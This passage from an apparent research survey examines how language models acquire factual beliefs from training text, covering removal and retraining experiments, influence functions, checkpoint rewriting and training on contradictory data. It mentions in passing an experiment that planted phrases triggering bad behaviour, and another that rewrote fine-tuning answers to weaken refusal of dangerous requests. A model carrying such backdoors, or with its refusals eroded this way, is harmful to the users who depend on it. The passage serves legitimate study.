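The two worlds can give opposite results. The dictator's propaganda office would have published the story that he was born in a mountain village wherever he was born, so a model that learned it from his official biography isn't responding to the facts. Yet the model looks responsive, because it stops repeating the story when developers delete every copy of the biography. With the tower, a model can look insensitive when it isn't. Suppose it infers "Paris" from a thousand accounts of people admiring the Seine from the top, and would have inferred "Rome" if they had described the Tiber. If developers delete only the sentences that say where the tower is,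 the model keeps its answer.

Removing documents imitates falsity fairly well when the fact is that some minor event took place. If a company had not recalled its turkey, nobody would have reported the recall, so the corpus in the closest world without the recall would lack those articles. The same is true of most minor accidents, ball games and local elections that might never have taken place. These resemble the events that scored in the middle of Zhang and colleagues' range. An experimenter still has to remove every report of the event, not just one.

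Removal also provides a baseline for experiments that retrain on altered documents. In the poet example, a model scores 0.10 when its training data never states the fact. Without that figure, an experimenter who changed the poet's birthplace in the text couldn't tell whether the remaining correct answers came from leftover evidence or from guessing.

### Estimates that avoid retraining

Training hundreds of models is out of the question at the size of current commercial systems, so much of the later work has looked for substitutes. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, need only the finished model and a sample of its training text. They split a passage into an opening and a continuation and compute a ratio:

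probability of the continuation after its own opening ÷ average probability of the continuation after randomly chosen openings

"United States of America" is fairly likely after many openings, so its ratio tends to be low. The phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of 3.0, and "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358. Tiwari and colleagues call a passage memorized only if the ratio is high and the continuation is likely enough after its own opening for someone to extract it.

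To compare their ratio with actual removal, they took 50 passages from a Wikipedia corpus and retrained a small model without each one in turn. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. They then applied it to two families of larger models, Llama and OPT. In the largest of these, between 55% and 90% of the passages that an older test would have classified as memorized merely had common continuations. In a set of passages that each occur only once in the training text, the share was about 40%. The threshold for a high ratio needs to be set separately for each model. The method isn't yet suited to fine-tuned models, because random openings from the original corpus no longer represent their training data.

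The ratio is much less useful for deciding whether a belief is sensitive than for deciding whether a recited passage reveals anything private. A continuation may be common only because thousands of writers put it in the training text, and it might disappear if they had written something else.

Influence functions are an older substitute, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly less. The calculation starts from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text is a list, with one entry for each weight, of how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. If the gradient for a training document z resembles the gradient for an answer q, then a change of weights that makes z more predictable also makes q more probable. The influence of z on q is:

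I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H, the Hessian, describes how the loss on the whole corpus curves as the weights change. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for how much changing different combinations of weights would harm predictions on other text. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

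Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the derivation assumes a model trained to a true minimum of the loss, which developers rarely reach. The formula also estimates the effect of only one document at a time, which is a more basic limitation here because it raises the problem of the thousand documents again.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how much less accurate influence methods become when many documents teach the same fact. They taught a model with four billion weights invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. Then they checked what share of those documents an influence method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of them. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%.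 For a method that approximates the Hessian more carefully, the share fell from 70% to 45%. A plain keyword search did well throughout, although the invented function names made the search easy.

Part of the reason is the loss. If P is the probability that the finished model gives to a token in a training document, the ordinary gradient for that token contains the factor 1 − P. Once a model predicts "Paris" with probability 0.95, the factor is 0.05, and the word that carries the fact contributes almost nothing to the document's gradient. Averaging over the document's other words dilutes that contribution further. The usual methods therefore have more trouble finding the source of a fact when the model has learned it well. When Yu and colleagues used a loss without that factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of documents that the methods found rose by 35 to 72 percentage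 points.

### Which passages move an answer

Researchers have also used influence estimates for fact tracing, finding the training passages behind a factual answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts for a model with eight billion weights across its entire training corpus, the 160 billion tokens of C4. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked all 365 million passages by estimated influence and examined the top ten. They also ranked the passages with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words.

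BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but those were often not the passages with the most effect on the model. To measure the effect, the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on a single passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Passages from the influence method raised it by 2.11% on average, and passages from BM25 by 0.83%. In a separate test on sentences from Wikipedia, the influential sentences raised the probability by 0.90%, and sentences known to state the fact by 0.52%.

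For facts whose two names appeared together in a hundred to a thousand passages, close to 40% of the most influential passages stated the fact. Most of the others contained at least part of one of the names. For example, when the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was a short biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in cases like this the model may be guessing from an association between names and nationalities.

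If the model arrived at its answer that way, the answer is true but insensitive. If Shumye had died in Nairobi, the biography of the professor in California would have been the same, and the model would still have said Addis Ababa. But a passage that doesn't state the fact can still support the answer. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which is a decent reason to answer "Dutch".

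The extra training step measures how much a finished model gains from training once more on a passage, so it can miss the passages that originally taught the model a fact. A model that already gives the right answer with probability 0.95 has little left to gain, so a thousand plain statements could have taught it the fact even if each now has almost no effect. Chang and colleagues mention this saturation as a possible reason why their method found fewer passages stating the most common facts. They also found that the influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, although the gap was still there at eight billion weights. They concluded that more capable models rely more on text that contains the facts.

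Retraining is a more direct check. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark, altered training data to contain false claims, such as by changing "Italy" to "Canada", and used influence estimates to pick out ten documents for each name. After these were removed and the model was retrained, it repeated the false claims less often, and the influence estimates chose the documents to remove better than simpler methods did. Removing ten documents presumably worked because few others repeated the claim. Sindlinger and colleagues reversed the order, first training small models with and without the sentences that carried a particular fact or point of grammar, then checking whether influence methods picked out those sentences. On average the methods chose relevant text, but it often lacked the fact or construction.

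The effect of deleting influential examples from a larger training set can be hard to detect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion weights, mainly to study whether the models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. They used influence estimates to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept each question and rewrote its answer. Deleting and reweighting had small, erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers reliably made the models decline more often or less often, as intended.

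The pattern was similar for refusal of dangerous requests. On one test, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly did most to encourage refusal left the score at 0.825, while rewriting them to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416. Rewriting randomly chosen examples lowered it to 0.631, which means that much of the drop came from the new answers rather than the choice of examples.

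These experiments concern habits of answering rather than facts, and Luo and colleagues leave other uses of the method to future work. But the reason that deleting and rewriting examples have different effects probably applies to facts too. Deleting an example leaves all the others that teach the same habit, whereas rewriting it adds an example that teaches the opposite. A corpus that doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower differs in the same way from one that places it in Rome.

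## Rewriting training text and retraining

To find out where a model would place the Eiffel Tower if it had been built in Rome, an experimenter would ideally rewrite the whole corpus and retrain from random weights. That takes about as much compute as training the original model. It takes less to return to a checkpoint partway through training, alter the text that came next, and resume training from there. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a general procedure for this in *Rewriting History* and use it to study how models learn facts.

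### Going back to a checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Let Mₜ be the checkpoint at time t, and Dₜ the batch of text that the model read between the previous checkpoint, Mₜ₋₁, and Mₜ. Nadkarni and colleagues make an altered batch, Dₜ^int ("int" for intervention), and train on it to get a counterfactual checkpoint, Mₜ^int:

- Actual: Mₜ₋₁ trained on Dₜ gives Mₜ.
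- Counterfactual: Mₜ₋₁ trained on Dₜ^int gives Mₜ^int.

The procedure has three stages:

1. Select test questions that show the behavior of interest, such as facts that Mₜ gets right and earlier checkpoints got wrong.
2. Match those questions to documents in Dₜ that might be responsible.
3. Alter the matched documents, retrain from Mₜ₋₁, and compare Mₜ^int with Mₜ on the selected questions.

Everything else stays the same, including the order of the other documents and the training settings. This requires a model whose developers have published its checkpoints and its training text in order. Nadkarni and colleagues used two versions of one such model, OLMo 2, with one billion and seven billion weights.

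Even so, training twice on the same text from the same checkpoint produced slightly different models. The researchers attribute this to how the work is spread over many processors. They therefore ran every condition, including the one with unaltered text, three or five times and compared averages.

In the experiments on facts, the experimenters altered the text by swapping whole documents. To suppress learning, they replaced the matching documents with unrelated ones from the next batch. To promote it, they moved matching documents forward from the next batch. They edited documents in place only in a separate study of gender bias, where they switched the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions. So the experiments on facts removed or added matching documents during one stretch of training, but never gave the model text that asserts a falsehood. The same procedure would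 allow an experimenter to insert one, for example by changing "Paris" to "Rome".

### Facts about two names

The first study used simple facts that link two names, such as "Ottawa is the capital city of Canada" or "Picasa is a product of Google". The model had to rank the right name above the other candidates. The researchers counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint that got it right, if every later checkpoint they tested did too. Most learning happened early, so they retrained the smaller model over stretches of 500 training steps and the larger one over stretches of 150, all within the first 3,150 steps. Each experiment covered between 62 and 371 facts.

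They first removed every document in the batch that contained both names in a target fact. These made up between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. If the model had learned the facts entirely from these joint mentions, accuracy should have dropped to the baseline.

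Removing every document that contained *either* name did suppress learning completely, but it meant replacing between 17% and 44% of the documents, so it is a much less specific test. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, which suggests that the retraining had not simply damaged the model. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because the model had only just learned the target facts but had learned some of the others earlier, and a short period of training on different text is presumably less likely to erase those.

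A model can learn Canada's capital from a batch in which no document mentions both Canada and Ottawa. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that it may have seen the pair in earlier batches, or connected them through a chain of documents. The way they score answers probably matters too. Suppose that earlier text had left the model giving "Ottawa" a probability of 0.30 and "Toronto" 0.31. The model would count as not knowing the answer, and almost any text that improved its grasp of Canadian geography could raise "Ottawa" above "Toronto". The experiment measures which text finally changed the answer, but much of the evidence may have come from earlier batches.

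When the researchers replaced the matched documents with ones expressing the same relation between other names, accuracy fell about as much as it did with unrelated documents. Training on the relation in general therefore did not make up for losing examples of the specific pair.

Adding documents had the opposite effect. Bringing joint mentions forward from the next batch raised accuracy on facts that the original model had not yet learned. But accuracy stayed below 100%, although the original model had learned all of these facts by the next checkpoint.

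### Exam questions

Many questions, such as "What do herpetologists study?", have no pair of names to search for. That example comes from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, which the second study used along with two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ. To find relevant documents, the researchers searched for each question together with its correct answer. They used the keyword search BM25 and DPR, which turns questions and documents into lists of numbers and compares the lists. They then replaced up to a thousand of the highest-scoring documents for each question.

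The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for documents chosen by BM25. Always picking the most common answer would score between 25% and 28%.

| Questions | Model size | Just learned, original text | Just learned, documents removed | Not yet learned, original text | Not yet learned, documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
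| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 20.4 | 47.1 |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 59.4 |

The columns for the original text show how much chance contributes. The original checkpoint answered all the "just learned" questions correctly because the researchers chose only questions it got right. Retraining on identical text lowered accuracy on those questions by 10 to 22 points. An experimenter who compared one altered run with the original checkpoint would have blamed that loss on the missing documents.

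The changes due to the documents are mostly larger than this, but they are only partial. After the removals, the models still answered roughly half or more of the questions correctly. After the additions, the smaller model was still below the baseline on OpenBookQA, and its accuracy there fell from 15.2% to 13.6% when the documents were chosen by DPR. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that adding relevant documents does not guarantee learning and that removing them does not always prevent it.

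The search methods explain part of this. The researchers asked GPT-5 to judge whether the twenty highest-scoring documents for each question contained enough information to answer it. Only 10% to 61% did, depending on the question set and the search method. On a smaller sample, a human judge agreed with GPT-5 moderately well. For the question about herpetologists, a guide for school pupils hoping to study zoology had enough information, but another high-scoring page, about telling reptiles from amphibians, did not. BM25 found more documents with enough information than DPR did, and its removals and additions had larger effects.

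A search can also miss documents that contain the answer. A profile of a woman who "catches snakes and frogs for her research at the museum" could help teach the fact while sharing few words with the question. Documents the search misses stay in the altered batch, and the model can still learn from them.

### Two names on the same page

As with Dante and Florence, removing every joint mention deletes both statements of the fact and pages that merely name the two. A report that a Canadian hockey team flew home to Toronto puts "Toronto" near "Canada" without mentioning capitals. A model that relies on such co-occurrence can be misled. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) cites earlier work in which models named Toronto as Canada's capital because the two names so often appear together.

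A model that relies on co-occurrence can still track the truth about some facts. If the Eiffel Tower had stood in Rome since 1889, its name would appear mostly alongside Rome's, and a model that only counted names would probably output "Rome". But suppose a model identifies Paris as the capital of France only because people mention it more than any other French city. If the French government had stayed in Versailles, Paris might still have been the larger and more famous city, as Toronto is in Canada. The model would then still output "Paris", so its actual answer, though true, is insensitive to the truth. Whether a model tracks the truth therefore depends partly on which features of the text determine its answer.

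In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the effect of co-occurrence without retraining, which they considered highly impractical. They studied BERT and similar models, an older type that fills in a missing word. In the training text, the web browser Safari shared a sentence with "Apple" 269 times and with "Google" 256 times. The researchers tested whether appearing most often with a subject made a name more likely to be the model's answer, compared with the runner-up. To separate the effect of these counts from knowledge of the relation, they also used sentences with a different meaning, such as "Safari was sold to __". There, a model should change its answer if it takes the meaning into account and keep answering "Apple" if it goes by counts.

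To estimate a causal effect without retraining, they used a standard adjustment:

P(answer | do(count)) = Σ_z P(answer | count, z) × P(z)

The term do(count) means setting the count by intervention instead of observing it. The sum compares cases that share the same background factors z, such as roughly how often the names appear together, and averages over them. For BERT's basic version, being the most frequent companion raised the chance of being chosen by 18.5 percentage points. A program that always gave the true answer would have scored 0.2. The effect varied by relation, averaging 57.6 points for capitals and 1.9 for birthplaces across 25 separately trained versions of BERT.

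The adjustment works only if the researchers have measured everything that affects both the counts and the answers, and Elazar and colleagues say that no one can test this assumption. *Rewriting History*, which Elazar later worked on, supplies the missing intervention for larger and newer models. Its results agree that joint mentions affect what a model learns, but joint mentions in the latest batch explain only part of it. Because the deleted documents included plain statements of the facts, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from co-occurrence alone. An experimenter could test this by deleting only the documents that state the relation from one copy of the batch, and only the mere joint mentions from another. That would mean classifying millions of documents, and Nadkarni and colleagues considered using GPT-5 impractical on that scale.

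### Repeating a fact and using it

Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of learning by writing the text themselves. They fine-tuned already trained models on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lions. One version of the text stated each fact outright in ten wordings. The other linked the names only indirectly, for example by saying that the capital of Andoria is colored green, that Copperton is colored green, and that other cities have other colors. In this version, the other cities appear near "Andoria" as often as Copperton does, so co-occurrence alone doesn't give the answer.

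They then compared two probabilities:

negation ratio = P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") ÷ P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the relation should have a ratio well above 1. After training on the plain statements, the ratio was close to 1, so the models were about as likely to say "Copperton" with "not" in the sentence as without it. After training on the indirect text, the ratio was clearly higher.

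The difference was just as clear when the models had to combine facts. A version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights answered direct questions perfectly after either kind of training. When asked which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, which requires two facts, it was right 38.8% of the time after training on the plain statements and 92.5% after training on the indirect text. A version with 70 billion weights did no better after training on the plain statements (35.0%).

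The two kinds of learning also seemed to affect different parts of the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. Zhang and colleagues undid the fine-tuning a few layers at a time to see which abilities disappeared. In models trained on the plain statements, answering direct questions depended on the middle layers. Answering multiple-choice questions, which takes a little more reasoning, depended on the lowest third of the layers after training on either kind of text. Resetting the upper two-thirds and training again on the same plain statements raised accuracy on the two-step questions from 38.8% to 51.2%.

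A rewriting experiment that asks only direct questions would miss this difference. If the text had named a different capital, the model trained on plain statements would presumably have named that city and appeared to follow the facts. But it could not have used the new capital to answer much else, so it would hardly count as believing the new statement in the sense used here. Nadkarni and colleagues asked about each relation between names in a single wording, so their first study can't show whether the models had learned the relation or only the wording.

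Still, ten stock sentences about an invented country are not much like ordinary training text. Zhang and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, and they suggest that models may learn common facts properly in pretraining because those facts appear in so many forms. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They looked for relations that a model represents linearly, so that one linear formula turns its internal representation of any musician into that of the musician's instrument. If the formula captures the relation, researchers can use it to change the representation of Miles Davis so that the model outputs "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument.

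Such formulas worked well for relations whose pairs of names appeared together often enough. The pairs had to appear together roughly one to two thousand times on average for two models with six and seven billion weights, and about 4,400 times for a model with one billion. It didn't matter when in training the pairs appeared. Frequent co-occurrence may therefore help a model learn a relation, instead of merely substituting for it. But Merullo and colleagues report correlations and did not retrain any model on text with altered counts. Pairs that appear together thousands of times probably also appear in many sentences that state the relation.

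### Ten experiments in one run

The short retraining runs in *Rewriting History* take little compute because they cover only a small part of training. *Train Once, Answer All* trains from scratch but reduces the compute per experiment by sharing one run among ten experiments. Its main model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 210 billion tokens in 100,000 steps, 200 times as many steps as one of Nadkarni and colleagues' 500-step runs. The researchers altered about 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the text, and each experiment had its own small share. One added facts about invented people and things, another added mathematical puzzles, and a third planted phrases that trigger bad behavior. A comparable public model served as the control, so the ten experiments needed only one long training run.

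In the experiment on invented facts, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts every 1,000 training steps and used the result to adjust how often they appeared in later text. Even after 26 million tokens of added text deliberately repeating the facts, the model answered only 25% of the questions about them correctly at the end of training.

Experiments can safely share a training run only if they don't affect one another. The researchers tested this in advance with short retraining runs, in which they trained a checkpoint on the material for one experiment and measured the results of all the others. They found no interference among the ten experiments, although the test wasn't suitable for the one on verbatim memorization. The same test did find interference between sets of standard exam questions, where training on the answers to an easy set of science questions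 raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points. The altered model's general ability hardly changed. It scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated questions, compared with 55.51% for the control.

An experimenter could use the same approach to change the birthplaces of a hundred minor poets in one run. It is less suitable for facts about the Eiffel Tower, because a thorough rewrite would alter guidebooks, novels and histories of Paris that other experiments might also need. The researchers warn against sharing a run when an experiment changes a large part of the text. Results also vary by chance from run to run, as the replays of unaltered text showed. Testing many similar facts at once averages out some of that variation, but a result about one fact would still need repeated runs.

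### Short stretches and small models

A model trained on altered text for 500 steps was still trained on the original text in every earlier step. If Mₜ₋₁ was already trained on a thousand documents that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then nearly all of Mₜ^int's training history differs from that of a model trained in a world where the tower has always been in Rome. Like supposing that engineers moved the tower last month, such a run mainly tests how training weighs new text against old.

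The effect might not last, either. Nadkarni and colleagues tested their models at the end of the altered stretch and didn't continue training on the original text. An experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* suggests that further training could have weakened the effect. The researchers scattered exam questions and their answers through the training text, and the model forgot much of what it had gained along the way. Questions that appeared four times gave the final model an advantage of only about one percentage point, compared with 19 points for those that appeared 144 times. A model that missed a few mentions of Ottawa early on would probably learn the fact later.

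These models are also small beside current commercial systems, and the evidence on how the results change with size is mixed. In *Train Once, Answer All*, which included models from 179 million to 2.7 billion weights, altered text generally had larger effects on larger models. On Nadkarni and colleagues' three sets of exam questions, adding documents helped the larger model more on every set, but removing them hurt it more on only one. Outside researchers can't run the same test on most commercial models because it requires the training text and checkpoints, which companies rarely publish.

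## Training text that contradicts itself

Suppose a poet was born in Leeds, and every document about her in a corpus says so. A model trained on the corpus will output "Leeds" whether it favors true claims or repeats the most frequent one. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by changing "Leeds" to "York" in half of the documents before training. A model that only copies frequencies should then give each city a probability of about 0.5. If the trained model reliably gives Leeds a higher probability, something besides frequency must be favoring Leeds, and the experimenter can change the text further to find out what.

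### What a copier of frequencies would score

Comparing the true answer with only one false answer can make a model seem to prefer the truth when it has merely reproduced the proportions in its training text. Suppose that half of the documents give the true answer, Leeds, and the other half are divided evenly among ten other towns. A model that copies these proportions gives Leeds a probability of 0.50 and each of the others 0.05. An experimenter who compares only Leeds with York, one of the ten, will find that the model favors the truth by ten to one. Dividing the false half among more towns would make this apparent preference stronger.

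Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoids this by comparing the correct answer with all the possible wrong answers together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong answer i))

In the example, the share is 0.50 / (0.50 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.50. When correct and incorrect versions are equally common, a copier scores 0.500 however many forms the errors take. This is the null, the score to expect if only frequency matters. Calculating the share requires a complete list of the possible wrong answers. A program that generates errors in mathematics can produce such a list, but nobody can list every false thing that people might write about a poet.

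### Correct and incorrect mathematics

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an error, so the two versions matched in frequency and format. In one corpus the errors were random. For example, a slip in the last step of simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x might give 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another corpus the errors were systematic, with the same false rule applied to every problem of a type. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives 2x + 5 for the same expression.

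The table gives the results for the four main model sizes, in percent, averaged over four training runs. The middle column shows how often the correct answer got a higher probability than the single error in the corpus. The last column covers only problems whose correct and false solutions were equally long, because shorter strings tend to get more probability.

| Weights | Random errors: correct answer's share | Random errors: pairs won by the correct answer | Systematic errors: correct answer's share |
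|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 49.3 |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct answer a share of 59.0%, nine points above the 50% expected with no preference. With a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect answer, the share was 59.4%. Comparing pairs makes the preference for correct answers look about four times as large as the share does, and suggests a strong preference even in models whose share is below 50%.

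Small models spread probability over wrong answers that were absent from their training text, so the low shares don't mean that these models preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems without errors, the correct answer's share was 64.1% for the smallest model and 99.7% for the largest. This spread could hide a weak preference for the truth, and on the second corpus a preference did appear in models with 12 million or more weights.

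The share could also be too high, because it leaves out any probability the model gives to strings other than the correct answer and the listed errors. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50, the listed errors 0.35, and strings that the error generator can't produce 0.15. The share would be 0.50 / 0.85, or about 0.59, even though the correct answer's probability is still 0.50. Krestnikov acknowledges that his checks don't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions. The nine points are therefore modest evidence of a preference for correct answers.

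Systematic errors produced no preference for the correct answer at any model size. Once the false rule was more common than the correct one, models followed it. The smallest model favored the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the texts used the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. Random errors had to be far more numerous to have a comparable effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct answer a 20% share, but the 86-million-weight model gave it 36.1%.

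The models also differed when they had to write out answers themselves. The largest model solved 52.8% of new problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on systematic ones. Part of this gap may arise because the software took the most probable continuation at each step. A correct answer can then rank first simply because the remaining probability is split among many different errors.

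Consistency protected most of the false rules Krestnikov tried, with one exception. That rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. Models of every size favored the correct answer over the rule's answer, with a share of 55.6% for the correct answer at 86 million weights. Krestnikov offers no tested explanation.

### Why scattered errors might lose

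The idea behind these experiments came from data compression. A model's loss on a text, measured in bits, is the length to which its predictions can compress the text. Training therefore pushes a model toward short descriptions of its corpus.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 multiplication problems, each with a right answer and a wrong one. The right answers all follow from a single rule, which might take 100 bits to write down. If each wrong answer is chosen at random from 16 possibilities, it takes 4 bits to record, or 4,000 bits for all of them. But if every wrong answer comes from the rule "multiply, then add one", they also take only about 100 bits. On this account, a model favors right answers over random errors because the errors take more bits to encode, but it may not favor them over a consistent false rule, which takes about as few bits as the true one.

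The example also shows a gap in the account. To get the lowest loss on random errors, a model should still give the right answer half of the probability and divide the other half among the 16 wrong ones. Random errors are hard to predict individually, but that alone is no reason to give them less than half in total. The model would do so only if it learned the predictable half of the corpus better than the random half, which is plausible if its size or training is limited.

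Krestnikov's direct tests did not support the account. In one, a false rule added an offset to a product, and he lengthened the rule by increasing the table of offsets from 1 entry to 4, 16 and 64. If models disfavored false rules according to their length, the correct answer's share should have risen as the table grew. At 86 million weights it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. An earlier version of the paper had relied on an experiment with several competing false rules, in which the correct answer won many more pairs as the number of rules grew. But its share did not rise, so he withdrew the claim. He now describes compression as the motivation for the work, not as a mechanism it measured.

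The predictability of the wrong answers mattered more than length. In a further experiment, Krestnikov fixed the list of possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem, and changed how the corpus picked one of them. In one version the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem selected one of ten offsets, a rule that a model can learn. For instance, a 3 might always mean "add 7". The table gives the correct answer's share, in percent, for larger models with a more recent design, tested on new problems. The null is between 50% and 51.3%.

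| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 418 million weights | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| By one consistent false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| By a digit that the model could learn to use | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

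When the model could learn which error to expect, the correct answer's share fell from about five points above the null to about seven below it. When the errors followed a fixed rule too complicated for the models to learn, the share was 53% to 56%, similar to the result with randomly chosen errors, so a pattern in the errors made a difference only if the model could learn it.

These models may simply have become less sure of the correct answers, and the results don't show that they came to prefer the false ones. At 474 million weights, the correct answer still got 65% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it with only the wrong answer that the digit selected. Much of the probability on wrong answers went to ones that the digit hadn't selected, which suggests that the models had only partly learned the pattern. With the consistent false rule, which is presumably easier to learn, the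 correct answer's share was 50%, although Krestnikov scored it against a single wrong answer instead of the whole list.

The preference also didn't grow with model size. Against random errors, a model with 3.08 billion weights did no better than one with 418 million. Model design may matter too, because an older type of model with 413 million weights reached only 51.2%. All of these models are small by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

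*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that models learning addition still performed well when up to 80% of the answers in part of their training data were random. Errors that came from the models' own earlier attempts, and so shared a bias, did more harm than random errors at a similar rate.

### From multiplication to birthplaces

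Rules generate the truths of arithmetic, but no rule generates the birthplaces of poets in general, and "born in Leeds" takes no fewer bits to encode than "born in York". If compression favors the true birthplace at all, it must do so through connections with other facts. A poet born in Leeds probably went to school there, and local newspapers may have written about her early prizes. Changing only her birthplace to York leaves those details without their obvious explanation, but a corpus that also moves the school and the newspapers to York is as coherent as the truth.

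Krestnikov found some evidence that such connections can count against a false rule. When he added checks that tied the results of a systematic error to other kinds of problems, the smallest models favored the correct answer in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. He didn't calculate the share for this experiment, so the figure may exaggerate the effect.

His test closest to ordinary facts used 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. He trained models on an equal mixture of original paragraphs and altered ones, in which he consistently swapped names, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models favored the original in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for it. But swapping names everywhere may do little more than rename things.

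When he replaced names at random instead, the list of possible errors was too long for the correct name's share of the probability to be a useful measure. Even models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct name at most about 6% of the probability when the list held nearly 2,800 alternatives. It is therefore still unknown whether models favor true statements over scattered errors about contingent facts more than frequency alone would explain.

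Scattered errors can also help a model give the true answer in a simpler way, which does apply to birthplaces. If half of the documents give a poet's birthplace as Leeds and the rest are divided among ten other towns, a model that only copies frequencies will still answer "Leeds" whenever the software picks the most probable answer. Such a model can even be sensitive to the fact. If the poet had been born in York, most writers would presumably have said so, their mistakes would have been scattered over other towns, and the model would have answered "York". This depends on the writers getting the fact right more often than they make any one mistake. That condition fails if half of them copy the same wrong entry from a reference book.

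When the training text gives two versions of a fact and no reason to prefer either, models seem to choose each about half the time. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four existing models, with between one and four billion weights, on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the text contained two biographies identical except for one detail, such as the university. The models gave the detail from the second biography for between 474 and 503 of these people, depending on the model and the test.

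The models retained the losing version. In one 48-layer model, confidence in the answer rose steadily until about layer 40, whether or not the training text had contained a contradiction. After that, the model trained on contradictory text became less certain. Amplifying a few of the components that most favored the losing version switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases for invented people and in 48% to 78% for real-world facts. Pham and colleagues suggest that models store the two versions separately and that the prompt determines which one prevails. If so, a model may change which version it asserts when the prompt is reworded. It would then lack the stable disposition that belief requires in the sense used here.

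### Newspapers against novels

When documents in a real corpus contradict each other, they usually differ in other ways too. One may be a news report and the other a short story. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether such differences affect which claim a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. For each person, five biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. They fine-tuned a model on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it assigned to short statements of each version.

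The preference score is the percentage of statements for which the model gave the higher probability to the version from a particular style. Each detail had only two versions, equally common, so a model that just copies its training text should score about 50.

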